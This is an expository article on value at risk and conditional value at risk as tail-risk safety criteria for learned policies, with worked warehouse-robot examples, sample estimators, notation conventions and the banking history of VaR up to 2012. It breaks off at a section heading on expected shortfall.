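# Value at Risk and Conditional Value at Risk as Safety Criteria for Learned Policies

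## Learned policies and the spread of their losses

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) measure how large the worst of a range of possible losses are. Both are defined for a chosen small fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. VaR is the loss level that at most this fraction of outcomes exceeds, and CVaR is the average loss within the fraction. Both measures come from finance, and roboticists and machine-learning researchers now use them to describe how badly a system that learned its behaviour from data may perform in the worst cases.

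### Policies, runs and losses

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. An engineer can write one by hand, such as "if the battery falls below 20%, drive to the charger." A learned policy is instead produced by training, usually as a neural network that turns camera images or other measurements into actions. Nobody can tell from the network's numbers what it will do in a situation that training rarely covered. Learned policies are already in commercial use. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reported the robotics company's statement that its model, which runs in live warehouses, had halved the number of human interventions that robots caused. That figure counts interventions but doesn't measure how much the worst ones cost.

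A policy can also be a workflow in which a program calls a language model several times to produce and review an answer. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to such workflows, which may be right on most runs but occasionally make a severe numerical error.

One complete execution of a policy, from a starting situation to an end, is a run (papers also write "episode" or "rollout"). Its loss is the total harm or cost that it brings. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, build this total up step by step. At time step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ that is never negative. The loss of a run with $T$ steps is the sum

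$$C = c(s_0, a_0) + c(s_1, a_1) + \dots + c(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}).$$

In the simulated locomotion tasks, the cost is 1 for every step where the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. A run has at most 1,000 steps, so its loss lies between 0 and 1,000. Much of the literature is written in terms of returns instead, where higher is better and the worst runs have the lowest values. Reversing the sign turns a return of −10 into a loss of 10, so that larger always means worse.

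A policy seldom produces the same loss twice. The starting conditions vary, such as where the parcel lies or whether the aisle is wet. The same action can also have different results because a wheel slips or a person steps out from behind a shelf. Many learned policies are themselves random, since the network outputs a probability for each action and the software then draws one. An evaluator can switch off this last source of variation. Tetteh and Fleming did so in their navigation tests by always taking the policy's mean action, but the losses still varied widely because every run began with a new layout of the task.

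The distribution of a policy's losses depends on both the policy and its surroundings. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data with physical robots, describes a case from earlier work in which a policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8. The starting conditions were identical, and the only difference was an unrelated change to the lab. VaR, CVaR and any other measure of a policy's losses apply to the conditions under which the runs took place and may not carry over to others.

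### How to describe a random loss

A probability distribution gives the possible values of a random quantity and how likely they are. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fair die, whose values are 1 to 6, each with probability 1/6. The cumulative distribution function gives, for every value $x$, the probability of a result no larger than $x$. For the die it is 4/6 at $x = 4$, or about 67%. Quantiles invert this function. The 80% quantile is the smallest value at which the function reaches 80%, which for the die is 5, because the function is about 67% at 4 and 83% at 5. The tail is the far end of the distribution, and for losses the upper end matters. If an evaluator looks at the worst 5% of a policy's 200 runs, the tail holds ten runs.

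An invented warehouse robot serves as the running example from here on. In each run it fetches a parcel. With probability 94% nothing goes wrong and the loss is 0. With probability 5% it damages the parcel, which costs 10, and with probability 1% it brings down a rack, which costs 1,000. The mean loss is

$$0.94 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10.5.$$

No single run ever costs 10.5. Of that sum, 10 comes from one run in a hundred.

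Outside invented examples, nobody knows these probabilities, so an evaluator has to estimate them from runs. Runs are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of another, as with repeated throws of a die. Robot tests easily break this condition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as possible causes of correlation between trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has robots do several jobs in one run without a reset, so a part dropped in the third job may still be in the robot's way in the seventh. Fifty such jobs in one run are one independent observation, and an analyst who counts them as 50 without modelling their dependence will overestimate the precision of the estimate.

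The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a sample and the true mean. For $n$ independent runs it equals $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$, the standard deviation, measures how far single losses typically lie from the mean. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs. For the warehouse robot, $\sigma$ is about 99.5, so the standard error after 100 runs is about 10, nearly as large as the mean. Reducing it to about 1 takes 10,000 runs.

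Robot evaluations are usually far smaller than that. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their training, cites one team's standard of 50 runs per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten runs estimate a success rate near 50% only to within about 30 percentage points, and 100 runs to within about 10. *Physical AI* notes that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, or about one failure in six runs. These figures are for success rates, where each run counts as 1 or 0, whereas the warehouse robot's loss can jump to 1,000.

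Some losses have no upper limit. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme losses falls slowly, like a power of their size. Suppose the chance of a loss above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ of at least 1. The chance is then 1% for losses above 10, 0.25% above 20, and still 0.01% above 100. If the chance instead shrank exponentially, as $10^{-x/5}$, it would also be 1% above 10, but 0.01% above 20 and 1 in $10^{20}$ above 100. The $1/x^2$ tail also has an infinite standard deviation, so $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ no longer gives a usable error. The warehouse robot strictly has no heavy tail, because its loss stops at 1,000, but someone who has watched only a hundred of its runs cannot know that.

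### What training usually optimises

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a policy by trial and error. The training program scores each step with a reward and adjusts the policy, nearly always to increase the average total reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that standard Q-learning, a basic method, estimates the expected return from a given state and action, which is the mean over all the ways the run might continue. Most methods of safe reinforcement learning also use a mean. They record a separate cost at each step and require the mean loss of a run to stay within a budget $d$, written $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$.

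Two hypothetical policies each have a loss budget of 25. The first loses exactly 10 in every run. The second, an illustration from Tetteh and Fleming, loses nothing in 90 runs out of 100 and loses 100 in the other ten. Both have a mean loss of 10, which is within the budget, so a training method that uses only the mean has no basis for preferring one to the other. But over the worst tenth of runs, the second policy's average loss is 100, four times the budget, while the first policy's is 10.

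The mean is the right measure in some settings. An operator who pays for a million independent runs of the warehouse robot a year will pay about 10.5 million, plus or minus about 0.1 million, and will hardly notice the spread. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, likewise accept the expected cost where the distribution is known to have no long tail. The mean is no longer adequate when many good runs cannot make up for one bad one, for instance because the falling rack kills someone.

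One fix is to keep the mean as the criterion but assign larger losses to disasters. If the fallen rack counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the robot's mean loss rises to 100.5, and training will discourage that outcome more strongly. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that this adds some sensitivity to the tail, but they warn that it can quickly become "cost function hacking" and that careless shaping can make a robot behave irrationally.

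Economists model risk aversion with utility functions in which each further unit of loss lowers utility by more than the one before. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that an ordinary reward function, which scores each step without regard to what came earlier, cannot express any of the standard functions of this kind. Intuitively, a policy can maximize the expected sum of such rewards by choosing actions from the present state alone, but avoiding a large total loss may require acting differently depending on how much has already been lost.

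### A limit on the mean, the tail or the worst run

A safety criterion can limit the worst loss that any run could produce, which is the opposite extreme from using the mean. Majumdar and Pavone consider this justifiable for low-level control, such as keeping a machine on a planned path, but too strict for a whole task. They write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". They also object to using the mean, and ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car's average behaviour is not to crash.

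A tail criterion requires the VaR or CVaR of a policy's loss to stay below a stated limit. It lies between a limit on the mean loss and a limit on the loss in the worst possible run. A policy with rare, severe losses can meet a limit on the mean if enough of its runs are harmless. A limit on the worst possible run takes no account of how unlikely that run is, so it rules out most useful policies. The warehouse robot's worst loss, for example, is 1,000 whether the rack comes down once in 100 runs or once in 100 million.

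Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot in a debris-filled disaster zone. If it plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path through the rubble, but if it plans for the average, it may take a path that ends the mission. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a history of the field, describes the risk-averse approach as a bridge between these two older ones. This description fits CVaR fairly exactly, because the tail mass $\alpha$, the chosen fraction of worst runs, determines where the criterion falls between them. At $\alpha = 100\%$ the criterion limits the mean loss, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a limit on the worst possible loss.

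The drawback of a tail criterion is that it depends on runs that are rare in any test. Bourigault and colleagues point out that each run of a language-model workflow requires several model calls, so the testing budget often limits how reliably anyone can measure rare, severe failures.

To use Value at Risk or Conditional Value at Risk as a safety criterion for a policy, one must first define both measures exactly, then choose one and set a tail mass and a limit. The next step is to estimate the chosen measure from the available runs and bound the estimate's error, since a lucky sample can make the estimate too low. Training can then target the criterion directly, and once the policy is in use, someone must check that the estimate still holds.

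## Defining and computing the two measures

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the smallest loss among the worst cases and CVaR as the average loss among them. They find it strange that financial risk managers most often ask for the smallest. Both descriptions must be applied carefully when many runs have exactly the same loss, as with the warehouse robot.

### Value at risk

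Let $C$ be the loss of a run and $\alpha$ the tail mass. The value at risk is the smallest level $z$ for which the probability of a loss of at most $z$ is at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

For the warehouse robot, the probability of a loss of at most $z$ is 94% for $z$ from 0 to just under 10, 99% from 10 to just under 1,000, and 100% from 1,000 up. At $\alpha = 5\%$, VaR is the smallest $z$ for which this probability is at least 95%, which is 10. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) explains that a smallest $z$ always exists because the cumulative distribution function never decreases and, at the point of a jump, already has its higher value.

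For any limit $c$, VaR is at most $c$ exactly when the loss exceeds $c$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the loss exceeds $c$ with probability at most $\alpha$, then $P(C \le c) \ge 1-\alpha$, so $c$ is one of the levels in the definition, and VaR, the smallest of these levels, is at most $c$. Conversely, if VaR is at most $c$, then $P(C \le c) \ge P(C \le \mathrm{VaR}) \ge 1-\alpha$, so the loss exceeds $c$ with probability at most $\alpha$. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview, defines VaR directly through the exceedance probability.

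Requiring VaR to be at most $c$ therefore limits the failure rate, where a run fails if its loss exceeds $c$. For example, a 5% VaR of at most 50 means that, on average, no more than one run in 20 has a loss above 50. Whether those losses are 51 or 51,000 does not affect whether the requirement is met.

VaR can also jump when the tail mass $\alpha$ barely changes. At $\alpha = 6\%$ the warehouse robot's VaR is 0, because a loss of 0 has a probability of exactly 94%. At $\alpha = 5.9\%$ the VaR is 10, and it stays at 10 until $\alpha$ falls below 1%, where it jumps to 1,000.

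### CVaR as an average of VaRs

The first definition of CVaR averages VaR over all tail masses up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

One can picture all possible runs in a line from worst to best, with VaR at tail mass $u$ as the loss at position $u$ along the line. The integral adds up the losses from the worst end to position $\alpha$, and division by $\alpha$ turns the sum into an average. For the warehouse robot, the first 1% of the line has a loss of 1,000 and the next 5% has a loss of 10. The worst 5% of runs therefore consists of the whole 1% with a fallen rack and four of the five percentage points with a damaged parcel:

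$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = 208.$$

If the fallen rack causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, VaR stays at 10 because the probability of a loss above 10 is still 1%, but CVaR rises to $(0.01 \times 10{,}000 + 0.04 \times 10)/0.05 = 2{,}008$.

The same difference appears with losses that vary smoothly. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the chance of a loss above $x$ is $1/x^2$, VaR at tail mass $\alpha$ is $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and CVaR is twice that. At a tail mass of 1%, VaR is 10 and CVaR is 20. In the exponential example, where the chance of a loss above $x$ is $10^{-x/5}$, the 1% VaR is also 10, but CVaR is only about 12.2.

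CVaR can be infinite even when VaR is finite. For example, if the loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$ for every $x \geq 1$, the 1% VaR is 100, but the average loss beyond it is infinite. CVaR is always finite if a run has a bounded number of steps and a bounded loss per step.

### CVaR as a minimum

The second definition does not require knowing VaR in advance. It comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

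$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_x \left\{ x + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-x)^+\big] \right\}.$$

Here $(C-x)^+$ is the excess of the loss over $x$, or 0 if the loss is below $x$. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, interprets the formula as a decision about reserves. A firm that faces an uncertain cost sets aside an amount $x$ now. Any part of the cost that the reserve doesn't cover is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at a tail mass of 5%. CVaR is the lowest total the firm can reach through its choice of $x$.

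With no reserve, the warehouse robot's total is 20 times its mean loss of 10.5, or 210. A reserve of 10 covers every damaged parcel but leaves 990 of the loss from the fallen rack uncovered, so the total is $10 + 20 \times 0.01 \times 990 = 208$. A reserve of 1,000 covers everything, but the total is 1,000. A reserve of 10 gives the minimum total, 208, which is the same value as before.

The best reserve is always VaR. One more unit of reserve costs 1 and saves $1/\alpha$ times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve. This is worth doing as long as that probability is above $\alpha$, and VaR is the first level at which it no longer is. CVaR is therefore

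$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C))^+\big].$$

*Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015) derives this expression from the average of VaRs in a few lines. The derivation uses the fact that the loss at a position drawn uniformly at random along the line of runs has the same distribution as the original loss. Each loss in the worst $\alpha$ of the line equals VaR plus its excess over VaR, and the other losses have no excess. The average over the worst $\alpha$ is therefore VaR plus the expected excess across all runs divided by $\alpha$, so the first two definitions agree.

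The formula also shows why CVaR changes smoothly with the tail mass while VaR jumps. At $\alpha = 6\%$, every reserve between 0 and 10 gives the warehouse robot the same total of 175. A slightly smaller tail mass makes 10 the single best reserve, so VaR moves from 0 to 10, but the lowest total hardly changes. The value of a minimum generally responds more smoothly to small changes than its location does, and Rockafellar and Uryasev consider this the fundamental reason CVaR is easier to work with. Their formula is also useful for training because a program can search for a good policy and the best $x$ at the same time.

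### CVaR as a worst case over changed probabilities

In the third definition, an imagined opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes to make the expected loss as large as possible. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and none may be more than $1/\alpha$ times the original. If $Q$ stands for the changed probabilities and $P$ for the original ones,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{Q \,\le\, P/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[C].$$

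At a tail mass of 5%, the opponent may multiply each outcome's probability by up to 20. To maximize the expected loss, it starts with the worst outcome and raises the probability of a fallen rack from 1% to 20%. The probability of damaged parcels could rise from 5% to 100%, but only 80% is left, so damaged parcels get 80% and harmless runs get zero. The expected loss is then $0.2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.8 \times 10 = 208$.

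Two inequalities show that this always equals the minimum formula. For any permitted $Q$ and any $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] \;\le\; x + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(C-x)^+\big] \;\le\; x + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-x)^+\big].$$

The first holds because a loss is never larger than $x$ plus its excess over $x$. The second holds because the opponent can make no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. So the opponent cannot raise the expected loss above the minimum over $x$. The opponent can reach that minimum by moving all the probability onto the worst $\alpha$ of runs, because the expected loss is then the average loss in that tail, which the previous argument showed equals the minimum. Embrechts and Wang prove the result with a lemma from the theory of statistical tests, while *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) proves it for any probability space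 with simpler tools.

By this definition, CVaR bounds the mean loss even when the assumed probabilities are wrong, as long as none is too low by more than a fixed factor. If the warehouse robot's 5% CVaR is 208, its mean loss is at most 208 in any other warehouse where no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as in the original. The guarantee excludes outcomes that were assigned zero probability, since 20 times zero is still zero. For example, it does not cover falling down a staircase if the robot has never worked near one.

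For a policy that acts over many steps, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) lets the opponent multiply the probability of each step's result by a separate factor, as long as the product of the factors along any one run is at most $1/\alpha$. The worst expected loss is again the CVaR of the whole run. If the limit is 20, the opponent could use a factor of 20 on a single step or about 1.03 on each of 100 steps, since $1.03^{100}$ is roughly 20. Errors of 3% in a simulator's step probabilities can therefore compound into a twentyfold error in the probability of a 100-step run.

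### When several runs have the same loss

Many texts introduce CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above VaR. For the warehouse robot at 5%, that is the mean over all runs with a loss of at least 10:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000}{0.06} = 175.$$

The result is too low because these runs make up 6% of the total, not 5%. The extra percentage point consists of damaged parcels at 10 each, which lower the mean. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 1,000, which is too high because it includes only the fallen racks, 1% of runs.

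CVaR lies between the two because it counts only part of the probability at VaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call splitting the atom. Of the 5% of runs that cost 10, four percentage points belong to the tail and one doesn't. The tail thus consists of four fifths damaged parcels and one fifth fallen racks, and $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1{,}000$ is again 208. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, make the same correction by subtraction. Converted to losses, their definition is

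$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}_{\{C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\}}\big] - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\,\big(P(C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha) - \alpha\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in its index holds and 0 otherwise. For the robot, the surplus probability is 1% and the formula gives $(10.5 - 10 \times 0.01)/0.05 = 208$.

If no single loss value has positive probability, the surplus is zero and all these versions agree. Rockafellar and Uryasev covered only such distributions in 2000 and extended the minimum formula to all others two years later. Acerbi and Tasche independently confirmed that the formula holds in general.

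The size of the error depends heavily on the tail mass, as the warehouse robot shows:

| Tail mass | VaR | CVaR | Mean of losses at or above VaR | Mean of losses above VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 105 | 10.5 | 175 |
| 6% | 0 | 175 | 10.5 | 175 |
| 5% | 10 | 208 | 175 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 10 | 505 | 175 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 175 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no such losses |

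At 6% and 10%, VaR is 0 and every run has a loss of at least 0, so the mean of losses at or above VaR is the overall mean. The same happens with any policy that fails in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its runs and loses nothing in the rest. Acerbi and Tasche give an example of this kind with two risky bonds. In a version with round numbers, a bond that loses 100 with probability 3% and otherwise nothing has a 5% CVaR of 60, while the mean of losses at or above VaR is 3. An evaluator who used the simpler formula for a fairly reliable robot would mistakenly report its average loss as the average of its worst runs.

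### Computing both measures from a sample

An evaluator with $n$ observed losses can give each run the probability $1/n$ and apply the same definitions. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest, so that $C_{(1)}$ is the largest and $C_{(n)}$ the smallest.
2. Compute $\alpha n$ and split it into a whole number $m$ and a remainder $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. The sample VaR is $C_{(m+1)}$, the largest loss after the first $m$.
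4. The sample CVaR is the sum of the $m$ largest losses plus $r$ times the next one, divided by $\alpha n$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{C_{(1)} + \dots + C_{(m)} + r\,C_{(m+1)}}{\alpha n}.$$

With $n = 200$ runs and a tail mass of $\alpha = 5\%$, $\alpha n$ is 10. The sample CVaR is the average of the ten largest losses, and the sample VaR is the eleventh largest loss. Acerbi and Tasche would take the tenth largest as VaR, but the difference rarely matters in a large sample.

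With 50 runs, $\alpha n$ is 2.5. Suppose the warehouse robot brings down one rack, damages two parcels and completes the other 47 runs without loss. The third-largest loss is 10, so the sample VaR is 10. The tail consists of the two largest losses and half of the third, so the sample CVaR is $(1{,}000 + 10 + 0.5 \times 10)/2.5 = 406$. Rounding 2.5 down to two runs would give 505, and rounding up to three would give 340. The true value is 208, and errors of about 200 in either direction are normal for this robot with so few runs.

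The minimum formula gives the same answer without sorting. In this sample the average excess over $x = 10$ is $990/50 = 19.8$, so the formula gives $10 + 20 \times 19.8 = 406$, and no other $x$ gives a lower total.

If $\alpha n$ is below 1, $m$ is 0 and both measures equal the largest observed loss. At a tail mass of 5%, this happens with any sample of fewer than 20 runs.

Ready-made quantile functions can give a different result from step 3, because many interpolate between neighbouring observations. For the 50 losses above, the numerical library NumPy gives a 95% quantile of 5.5 by default, which is a loss the robot can't have in any run.

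The sample CVaR approaches the true CVaR as the number of independent runs under the same conditions grows. Acerbi and Tasche prove this for the average of the $m$ largest losses, if the expected loss in the tail is finite. The sample VaR has no such guarantee when several levels fit the definition. At a tail mass of 6%, the warehouse robot's sample VaR is 10 if more than 6% of the observed runs had a loss and 0 otherwise. Since the true share is exactly 6%, the sample VaR keeps switching between 0 and 10 however many runs the evaluator adds, while the sample CVaR settles at 175.

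### Converting other conventions

Papers differ in whether they describe losses or returns, in whether their parameter is the tail mass or the confidence level $1-\alpha$, and in what they call CVaR. The first two differences alone allow four combinations, and authors seldom warn readers which one they use. The warehouse robot's CVaR at a tail mass of 5% would appear as follows:

| Source | Outcome variable | Parameter | Printed CVaR |
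|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | 0.95 | 208 |
| Embrechts and Wang | loss | 0.95 | 208 |
| Acerbi and Tasche | profit | 0.05 | 208 |
| *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* | reward | 0.05 | 208 |

Finance papers that start from profits usually reverse the sign within the definition, so the result is again a loss. Reinforcement-learning papers often don't, and in those papers a higher CVaR is better. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) averages the lowest returns, which would give −208, and its worst case over changed probabilities is a minimum instead of a maximum. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also averages the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of returns.

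Switching from losses to returns can change VaR when several levels fit the definition. In the 2023 work on model-based reinforcement learning, VaR is the smallest return whose cumulative probability reaches $\alpha$. For the warehouse robot at 6%, this is a return of −10, or a loss of 10, while the definition for losses gives 0. CVaR is the same under both definitions.

The formula for CVaR is a more reliable guide to what $\alpha$ means than the name a paper gives it. A factor of $1/\alpha$ in front of the expectation means that $\alpha$ is the tail mass, and a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$ means that it is the confidence level. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), for example, calls $\alpha$ a confidence level, but its formula divides the expected excess by $\alpha$, which makes it the tail mass. If the bracket contains the outcome minus the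 threshold, the outcome is a loss, and if it contains the threshold minus the outcome, the outcome is a return. When a paper gives no formula, its typical values of $\alpha$ usually show which convention it uses. A value of 0.95 is probably a confidence level, since hardly anyone is interested in the worst 95% of runs.

Expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile are usually other names for CVaR. The thesis *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) traces "average value at risk" to a textbook by Föllmer and Schied. "Superquantile" is common in engineering and optimization. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) uses this name because it refers to the familiar quantile and isn't tied to one field of application. *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (2026) also uses it, with a confidence level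 $p$, and mentions VaR and CVaR only as the financial names.

Some authors use "tail value at risk" and "tail conditional expectation" for CVaR, while others use them for the mean of losses at or above VaR. For the warehouse robot, that mean is 175, whereas CVaR is 208. "Mean shortfall" can refer to the mean of losses strictly above VaR, and "mean excess loss" to that mean minus VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev listed "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as synonyms of CVaR in 2000, and distinguished the terms only in their later paper on general distributions. The word "conditional" is also slightly misleading, as Acerbi and Tasche point out, because with discrete losses CVaR need not be the mean loss under any condition on the loss alone. For the warehouse robot, CVaR includes exactly four of every five runs that damage a parcel, and no condition on the loss can pick out that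 share.

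## How banks came to use the two measures

Value at risk grew out of the question of how much capital banks and securities firms should hold. Capital is the owners' money, so it absorbs losses before clients or depositors lose anything. A firm with too little capital may not survive a bad month, but holding a lot of it is expensive.

### From fixed percentages to probabilities

*History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces capital rules back to 1922, when the New York Stock Exchange required its members to hold capital equal to 10% of their own positions and of what customers owed them. By 1929 the percentage was at least 10% for government bonds, 30% for other securities that were easy to sell and 100% for the rest. Such rules do not account for whether two positions tend to lose money at the same time, and they contain no explicit probability of a loss.

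VaR draws on portfolio theory. In 1952 Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy independently published methods for choosing investments that took into account how strongly their returns vary together. Roy's method used an upper bound on the probability that the return falls below a "catastrophic" level. This is close to a limit on VaR, which also restricts the probability of a loss beyond a chosen level. But computers of the time could not handle the calculations for a realistic portfolio.

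The US Securities and Exchange Commission required firms to deduct a percentage of each position's value when they calculated their capital. In 1980, after a period of very volatile interest rates, it set these percentages from past returns so that they would cover the losses of a 30-day liquidation with 95% confidence. Holton considers this a rudimentary VaR, with a horizon of one month and a tail mass of 5%.

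### One number for a whole bank

During the 1970s and 1980s, trading in currencies, oil, options and swaps grew quickly, and each trading desk measured risk in its own units. An oil desk knew what it would lose if oil fell by a dollar, and a currency desk knew what it would lose if the yen fell by 1%, but a bank could not simply add the two figures.

J.P. Morgan built a system in the late 1980s that made them comparable. Every day, trading units emailed how sensitive their positions were to several hundred market prices and rates. The system combined these sensitivities with estimates of how much each price or rate varied and how they moved together, to get the standard deviation of the change in the bank's total value. The bank assumed this change was normally distributed. For a normal distribution centred on zero, VaR at a tail mass of 5% is 1.645 times the standard deviation.

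Suppose the oil desk's daily result has a standard deviation of \$3 million and the currency desk's \$4 million. If the two are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ million, and VaR is about \$8.2 million. If they always rise and fall together, the standard deviation is \$7 million and VaR is about \$11.5 million. From 1990, the bank's VaR appeared with its profits and losses in a report for the Treasury meeting at 4:15 each afternoon. The report then went to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone.

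Clients who saw the system at a conference in 1993 asked to buy it. J.P. Morgan didn't sell software, so it gave away the method and the data under the name RiskMetrics. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), a later guide by the model's developers, dates the release to October 1994, as does Holton, though some accounts say 1992. A WatersTechnology report from the weeks after the launch, *Morgan' Riskmetrics Crunches Numbers On Suns ... For Now*, refers to coverage on 17 October, which fits the October date. Every day, users could download volatilities for 328 series and a correlation for each pair of them, 53,628 in all.

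Holton thinks RiskMetrics made VaR widely known but was not a technical breakthrough. The timing helped, because Orange County in California announced losses of about \$1.7 billion in 1994, and the British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after one trader had lost \$1.4 billion.

Critics soon questioned how reliable VaR figures were. In 1997 Marshall and Siegel gave the same portfolios and market data to eleven software vendors that had all implemented the RiskMetrics method, so the answers should have been identical. The standard deviation of the answers was 1% of the median for currency forwards but 21% for interest rate swaps. A year later Ron Dembo, who ran a risk software company, objected that the estimation error was often large enough to make the figure almost meaningless.

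### The Basel rules of 1996

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and banking supervisors agree on international standards, did not specifically address market risk in its first capital accord of 1988. In 1993 it proposed a fixed formula for market risk, which many banks considered a step back from the models they already used. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the compromise. A bank could use its own model if it calculated VaR daily at a tail mass of 1%, for price changes over ten trading days and from at least one year of data. Its capital requirement on day $t$ was

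$$\max\left\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\;\; 3 \times \frac{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1} + \dots + \mathrm{VaR}_{t-60}}{60}\right\}.$$

If a bank's VaR averaged \$20 million over the last 60 business days and was \$35 million yesterday, it needed \$60 million in capital, three times the average. Yesterday's VaR set the requirement only if it was higher than that.

Many banks thought a factor of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor at all. The Committee replied that market prices have fatter tails than the normal distribution, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. It added that VaR usually ignores trading within the day and that many models use simplified methods to value complex positions. The factor of 3 was a judgement about how much these weaknesses might matter. The Committee could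 raise it for banks whose actual losses exceeded their VaR too often.

The ten-day horizon caused a sampling problem. One year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, and at a tail mass of 1% the sample VaR of 25 losses is the largest of them. Banks could avoid this by scaling up a one-day VaR, usually by multiplying it by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The Committee allowed scaling in order to limit the burden on banks. Multiplying by $\sqrt{10}$ is exact if daily changes are independent and normally distributed around zero, but the Committee had just given fat tails, which a normal distribution lacks, as a reason for the factor of 3.

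### Losses beyond VaR

In the 2008 financial crisis, the capital that banks held against trading losses proved too small. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) gives several reasons, most of them to do with the data and the time horizon. Banks had estimated VaR from recent, calm years. The prices of some structured credit products had hardly moved before the crisis, so their history contained little sign of the danger. The rules also wrongly assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days.

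One problem was VaR itself, which gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5%, collecting a premium and paying out only if the event occurs. At a tail mass of 1%, the VaR of this position is at most zero, whether the payout is \$10 million or \$10 billion. CVaR would increase with the payout, but it would not have solved the other problems, because a CVaR estimated from the same calm years is also too low.

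J.P. Morgan's own VaR became an example of both kinds of problem in 2012. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank first reported a VaR of \$67 million for its Chief Investment Office in the first quarter. In May it disclosed a \$2 billion trading loss in that office and restated the VaR as \$129 million. The lower figure came from a new model that the bank had introduced without announcing it, and the higher one came from the model it had used in 2011. Both models had given the same VaR, \$60 million, for the first quarter of 2011.

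The loss was about 30 times the first VaR figure and 15 times the second. These ratios alone don't prove either model wrong, because VaR is not an upper limit on losses and a bank's published VaR normally covers a much shorter period than such a loss takes to build up. The change of model is more worrying, because it roughly halved the reported risk. Switching to CVaR would not have prevented this, because CVaR depends on the same model of possible losses.

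### The change to expected shortfall

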